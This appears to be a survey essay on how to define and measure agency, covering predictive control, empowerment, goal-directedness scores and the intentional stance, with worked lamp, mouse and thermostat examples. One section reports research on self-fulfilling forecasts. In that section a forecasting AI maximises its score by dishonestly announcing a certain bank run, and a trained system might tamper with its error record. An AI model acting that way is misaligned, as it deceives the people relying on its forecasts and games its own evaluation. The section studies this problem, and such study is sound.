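### A forecaster in a vault and a thermostat on a wall

Predictive power alone does not seem to be enough for agency. Suppose a machine sealed in a vault can predict everything that happens outside but cannot act or communicate. If agency were predictive accuracy, nothing would have more agency than this machine. Someone might defend that conclusion by comparing the machine to a completely paralysed person who still follows events and makes plans, and whom many people would call an agent. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this use of the word but set it aside because they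 are interested in systems that act. The comparison is also not very convincing, because the paralysed person would act if they could, and we have no reason to think the machine would.

This case is not a counterexample to predictive control, because the machine has only one available action, doing nothing, and so scores 0 bits. That holds only while the vault stays sealed, since issuing one forecast instead of another is an action once someone reads the forecasts.

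The thermostat is the opposite case, since it steers the temperature without forecasting anything. A defender of the foresight view can reply that a thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, and that its designers did any necessary predicting. However, *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026), which surveys how six areas of research model agents, reports that control theorists accept a target value and a feedback loop as a minimal form of agency.

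Predictive control doesn't settle whether agency is a degree of predictive power, because a thermostat's score depends on whose predictions are used to calculate it. "Heater on" and "heater off" reliably lead to different temperatures, so the thermostat can have 1 bit of control when the score is calculated from the true probabilities. A person who understands the heater and works it by hand would have the same score, so this version doesn't require foresight. If the score is calculated from the thermostat's own beliefs, it is 0 bits because the thermostat has none, even though it clearly controls the room's temperature, keeping it at 20°. Foresight seems to be one way of getting control, but a single simple task doesn't require it.

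### Making the world dull

An agent can also become more accurate by making its surroundings easier to predict. For example, a loose wire might make a desk lamp do the opposite of its switch setting one time in ten. The agent could stop mispredicting the lamp by either mending the wire or removing the bulb.

| What the agent does | Variety | Uncertainty left | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
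| Leaves the lamp alone | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Mends the wire | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Takes out the bulb | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

*predictability is underrated* offers a partial defence of such behaviour, arguing that a lot of human effort goes into making things predictable. For example, a writer who publishes regularly gains regular readers, and both benefit because they can plan. This argument fits mending the wire but not taking out the bulb, which makes the lamp predictable by making it useless. Predictive control distinguishes the two cases because it measures variety as well as accuracy, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell them apart.

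When a manager and an employee share a lamp that either can switch on, and the employee flips their switch at random, the manager has 0.32 bits of control over the lamp. If the manager disconnects the employee's switch so that the employee can no longer interfere, this rises to 1 bit. The increase is correct as a measure of the manager's power over the lamp, but it seems wrong as a measure of how much of an agent the manager is, because the manager is no better at predicting, planning or acting than before.

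### Forecasts that make themselves true

Abram Demski's series *Partial Agency* includes a story about Predict-O-Matic, a machine built only to make accurate forecasts (abramdemski, 2019). But people act on its forecasts. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy, and stocks rise. The machine may therefore be steering the world through its forecasts, even though it has no motors.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the mathematics of such forecasts. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

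f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is honest if it matches the probability that results from publishing it, so that f(p) = p. This happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts. Under this rule, a forecast made with certainty scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
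|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

To get the best score, the forecaster should announce that a run is certain. This will probably ruin the bank, and the forecast is dishonest, since the chance of a run is only 94.6%. The quadratic rule is "strictly proper", which means that honesty is the only best strategy when forecasts don't affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can reward a dishonest forecast more than an honest one when forecasts do affect events. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that make the best forecast as close to honest as anyone likes, provided that forecasts have a limited influence on events. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

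A trained forecaster may not learn to exploit its influence. The opening post of Demski's series, also called *Partial Agency*, argues that ordinary training on questions and answers discourages this. Suppose a network could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. Training would weaken the parts of the network that produced the worse answer and strengthen the parts that answered the easier question well, which needn't be the same parts. Reinforcement learning lacks this safeguard because it gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that training might still produce a system that aims for a low recorded error, and that such a system could tamper with the record.

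A forecast can also make itself true without anyone aiming at that result. Suppose the newspaper replaces each forecast with the chance of a bank run that forecast produced. The forecasts settle at 10% if the first is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above 60%, even though nobody has chosen a bank run. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* similarly argues that a forecaster may produce such prophecies even if it has only a rough, outside view of itself.

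Predictive control deals with half of this problem. Accuracy is 0.82 for both the honest forecast of 10% and the honest forecast of 90%, and it doesn't reflect the forecaster's ability to bring about either. Predictive control compares what would follow from different forecasts. The chance of a run ranges from about 8% to 95% depending on the forecast, which gives the forecaster about 0.65 bits of power over the bank. But a forecaster that announces a run in order to cause one has the same 0.65 bits as one that reached the same forecast without that aim. Telling them apart requires checking whether the forecaster would publish something else if its readers reacted differently. MacDermott and colleagues call this adaptation, and it isn't part of predictive control.

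### Foreseeing one's own choice

An agent that predicts everything would also predict its own actions. If it is already certain that it will set the switch up, it sees only one possible outcome and seems to have no options left. On this reasoning, an agent with complete foresight would have no control. Demski describes a milder form of the problem, in which an agent fails to use some of its influence because it already knows how things are and can't imagine them going differently.

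One reply is that nobody can predict themselves completely. An entry in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) argues that people couldn't predict their own actions even if the world were as deterministic as a computer program. An agent that always does the opposite of what it has just predicted can never predict itself correctly. But this reply makes an agent's freedom depend on its ignorance, and it doesn't address easy predictions, since most people know that they will not jump off the next bridge they cross.

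MacDermott and colleagues give a better answer, that a decision can be free in their sense even if it is caused and easy to predict. The person on the bridge can jump, and their confidence that they won't doesn't change what would happen if they did.

Predictive control therefore avoids this problem if it is measured as potential power, which doesn't depend on the agent's likely choice, but not if it is measured as effective empowerment, which is zero for any agent that always does the same thing. The agent may use its forecasts of the lamp in the calculation, but it has to leave out the forecast of its own choice.

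### The intentional stance

The predictability view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between different strategies for predicting things. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a thing's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as if it were a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. On this view, calling something an agent is justified when the intentional stance is the more useful strategy.

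*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a curved path. Supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of the path, but Newton's laws do, so the physical stance is better. A game-playing computer is at the other extreme. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description and a good guide to its play. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

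### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. If an observer considers the two equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

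Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. Described as an agent, it was heading for one of the balloons but could make mistakes. The table scores each description by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's path. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 7 means that the better description gave the path about 1,100 times the probability.

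| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These results mostly match intuition. An inefficient route can still be strong evidence of a goal if the balloon is hard to reach by accident. When the movement is random, the calculation gives a 92% probability of a device, even though neither description predicts the movement well.

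The result for switching balloons depends on the extra assumption that agents occasionally change their goals. With a fixed goal, the agent's figure is 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the same path looks like a device's. The classification therefore depends on which goals and mechanisms the observer thought to include.

A ball rolling along a corridor shows how serious this can be. Suppose it moves ten cells to the right, towards one of the balloons and away from the other three. The formulas give these ten moves a probability of 1 in 44 if the ball is an agent and 1 in 286 if it is a device, which makes the probability that it is an agent 87%. The device description does worse because it initially treats all four directions as equally likely, and expects the ball to keep going the same way only after it has done so for several moves. An observer who had seen balls before would expect this from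 the start, and would not need to assume a goal to predict the ball's moves.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* builds on the same idea but compares predictions based on the goal with random guesses instead of with predictions based on a mechanism. The procedure for a single decision is as follows.

1. Choose a possible goal and express it as a utility U.
2. Predict what systems of every level of competence would do if they had that goal. At each level, the prediction is the most random policy that achieves the required average utility, so that it assumes as little as possible. These policies have the form

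   π(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

   where s is what the system observes, d is its decision and the sum covers all the decisions d′ it could make. When β is 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play.
3. Find the β that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Score the system by how much better that prediction is than a random guess among its n options:

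   goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [log₂ π(d | s) − log₂(1/n)]

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β is about 0.69, which predicts exactly that behaviour, and the score is

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits

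A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so it gives 0.69 instead of 1.) A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a negative β predicts it perfectly. The paper suggests giving such scores a minus sign if a positive score seems wrong.

The score measures evidence for a goal, not how much the system wants it. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target area at the edge of a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target, the score for perfect play fell, because doing well became less surprising. Scores also depend on the choice of variables. If the goal can be any function of the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score.

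The lamps show how far this is from a measure of power. Here the goal is for the lamp to be lit.

| Agent and lamp | Empowerment | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Always sets the switch up, working desk lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always sets the switch up, wire reverses the lamp 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Always sets the switch up, wire reverses the lamp 49% of the time | 0.0003 bits | 1 bit |
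| Always sets the switch up, street lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Flips the switch at random, working desk lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The agent in the third row is completely predictable and nearly powerless. Setting the switch up is still very slightly better, so the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. Its score would drop to zero only if it lost all influence. The agent in the last row has the most potential power over the lamp that any agent could have, but assuming that it wants light, or darkness, doesn't help predict its behaviour. So if agency is predictability, it can't also be a measure of power.

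### The observer who knows too much

A more basic objection to the predictability view is that agency seems to vanish as observers learn more. Someone who knew the state of every neuron in the mouse could predict its next move without assuming that it wants cheese. The intentional stance would add nothing to that observer's predictions, so under this view the mouse would stop being an agent even though the mouse itself had not changed.

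Orseau and colleagues accept that agency is relative to an observer, and they call their definition relative. Their formalism makes the difficulty precise if the list of devices includes every possible computer program, with shorter programs counted as more likely. One of those programs works out and takes the best action for any given goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore requires at most a fixed number of extra bits, whatever the agent does and however long it acts. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, or choosing the starting probabilities to suit the observer's knowledge and computing power. With either change, the intentional stance is useful because observers have limited time.

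*Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the objection because it uses random guessing as the baseline, which is the same for every observer. The mouse scores 1 bit however much the observer knows about its neurons. But the measure also gives high scores to some things that are clearly not agents. Suppose a ball sits on a board that may tilt left or right, and it always rolls towards the lower side. If the ball's direction counts as a decision and reaching the lower side as the goal, the ball scores 1 bit, the same as the best mouse.

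A defender of this view could use Kenton and colleagues' test to exclude the ball because, unlike the mouse, it would keep rolling the same way whatever the consequences. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions tests of this kind for separating true goals from spurious ones, but leaves them to future work. They would probably work, but they would change the view, because agency would then depend on how a system responds to interventions as well as how well a goal predicts its behavior.

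### Agency as a useful compression

Hallgren defends the observer's role. On this account, a description such as "it has a goal" or "it has a memory" compresses behaviour, and scientists choose whichever compression best predicts what they care about.

Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists can model it as a network of tubes in which each segment corrects its own deviation from a target density and exchanges material with its neighbours, with no memory or plan. Developmental biologists treat its parts as competent agents that coordinate. Computer scientists see a distributed search for short paths, and cognitive scientists would mostly deny that it is an agent, because it has no mental representation of a goal. These descriptions lead to different predictions. For example, the cognitive scientists'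 model implies that the mould can't transfer what it has learned to a new maze, while the biologists expect it to adapt to unfamiliar disturbances. Hallgren argues that each description works in some contexts and none is simply wrong.

This explains well why experts disagree about what counts as an agent, but it gives less support to the idea that agency comes in degrees. Hallgren tabulates which features each of six fields needs in its models. All six need goal-directedness, but only cognitive science needs a theory of mind (the ability to model what others think). The table shows which features are useful for different purposes, but not how much agency the slime mould has.

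*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) draws a more sceptical conclusion from similar premises. It argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score describes only how well a system fits a particular model. One of its examples is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so it scores zero for that goal, as does a mouse with no interest in cheese. The paper also asks how one could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

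The empty maze is a weaker objection than it seems. A score of zero there means that the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence of goals, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* itself warns against reading a lack of evidence as a lack of goals. One could put cheese in the maze and test the mouse again. Choosing between similar goals is harder. New experiments can distinguish any two of them, for example by offering the mouse bread, but other goals will always fit everything the mouse has done so far.

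Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that systems don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But goals are hard to detect from raw weights, and testing each network on a few examples would probably have revealed its task. The result is therefore stronger evidence that this detection method doesn't work than that the networks have no goals.

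### Being given an army

Another worry about both views is that they may conflate agency with power. In a forum discussion about how to detect agents, one commenter proposed that something has more agency the more that good models predict its behaviour through its large-scale effects on the world. The commenter noted that, under this definition, giving someone an army increases their agency. They weren't sure whether this was a fault, and suggested defining power separately, as the degree to which something has large effects on the systems around it.

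Predictive control has the same feature. Suppose a clumsy agent has ten desk lamps and its hand slips one time in ten on each switch. It has 5.3 bits of control, while an agent that never slips but has only one lamp has 1 bit. The clumsy agent can bring about more, so predictive control ranks the two correctly by power, but it is a poor measure of which one is better at acting.

One could correct for resources by dividing each score by the highest score any agent could achieve with the same equipment. The clumsy agent then scores 0.53 and the careful one 1. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a related method by Everitt and colleagues, who test a system's capabilities, work out the best it could do with them, and compare its actual performance with that. This separates a system's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to reach it.

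These corrections depend on what counts as equipment. Clearly, an army is equipment and good judgement is not, but a steady hand, a good memory or a loyal assistant could be classified either way. If the clumsy agent's unsteady hand counts as equipment, the agent's corrected score rises from 0.53 to 1. This is again a question of where to draw the boundary between agent and environment, and the choice changes how much of an agent's success counts as skill.

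### Agency as unpredictability

Some people have the opposite intuition, that a thing is less of an agent the easier it is to predict. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, starts from this intuition, holding that a system isn't free if a short formula describes everything it does, and from the idea that agents are good at achieving long-term goals. Together these produce a paradox, because an ideal agent would always do the best thing, which would make it predictable and therefore not an agent.

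Kapelko avoids this problem by identifying the agent with its accumulated experience instead of its program. Predicting the agent would then require knowing everything that had happened to it, as well as the formula it follows. Kapelko describes agency as a balance between curiosity, which leads the agent into situations it can't yet predict, and empowerment, which brings those situations under its control.

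The coin lamp shows why empowerment is needed, since no short formula describes the lamp's history, yet it is not an agent. The appeal to experience is less successful because a person's memories are part of their present state, so someone who knew that state completely would not need the person's history as well. Kapelko's condition therefore works only if "state" leaves out memory.

The formula has problems too. In it, an agent minimises the sum of a curiosity term and an empowerment term, but doing so would reduce the agent's empowerment. The paper also describes curiosity in one place as minimising prediction error and in another as a reward for prediction error. These would lead to very different behaviour, since an agent that avoids prediction errors may prefer a dull room, while one that seeks them will leave it. Kapelko concedes that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

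The paradox may come from confusing predictions of results with predictions of the steps that lead to them. It can be safe to predict that a chess champion will win even when nobody can say what her next move will be. People who associate agency with predictability are usually thinking of results, while those who associate it with unpredictability are usually thinking of the steps.

### Can one scale order all these cases?

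MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency: how many options a system has; how much it influences the world; how quickly, how effectively and how robustly it adapts; how easily it takes on new goals; how consistently it pursues a goal over time; and whether it tries to preserve itself. On these dimensions, a human is clearly more of an agent than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat. But AlphaGo pursues its goal more consistently than any human and has far fewer options, so neither is more of an agent overall.

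Ranking such cases on a single scale requires choosing how to combine the dimensions, and the choice can reverse the order. Suppose foresight and control are each scored from 0 to 1. The forecaster in the vault scores 1 for foresight and 0 for control, the thermostat scores 0 and 1, and an animal scores 0.4 for each. Adding the scores puts the forecaster and the thermostat first at 1 and the animal last at 0.8. Multiplying them puts the animal first at 0.16 and the other two at 0. Multiplying seems closer to what people mean by agency, since a system with only foresight or only control seems to lack part of it. But this is a judgement about the meaning of the word, which no experiment on the three systems could confirm.

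*decomposing agency capabilities without desires* points out that an agent may also take different features from different systems, as countries and large organisations do. If someone opened the vault and let a person act on the machine's forecasts, the two together could plan and carry out things that neither could manage alone. Any single scale would have to rank the pair far above the machine, although the machine itself would not have changed.
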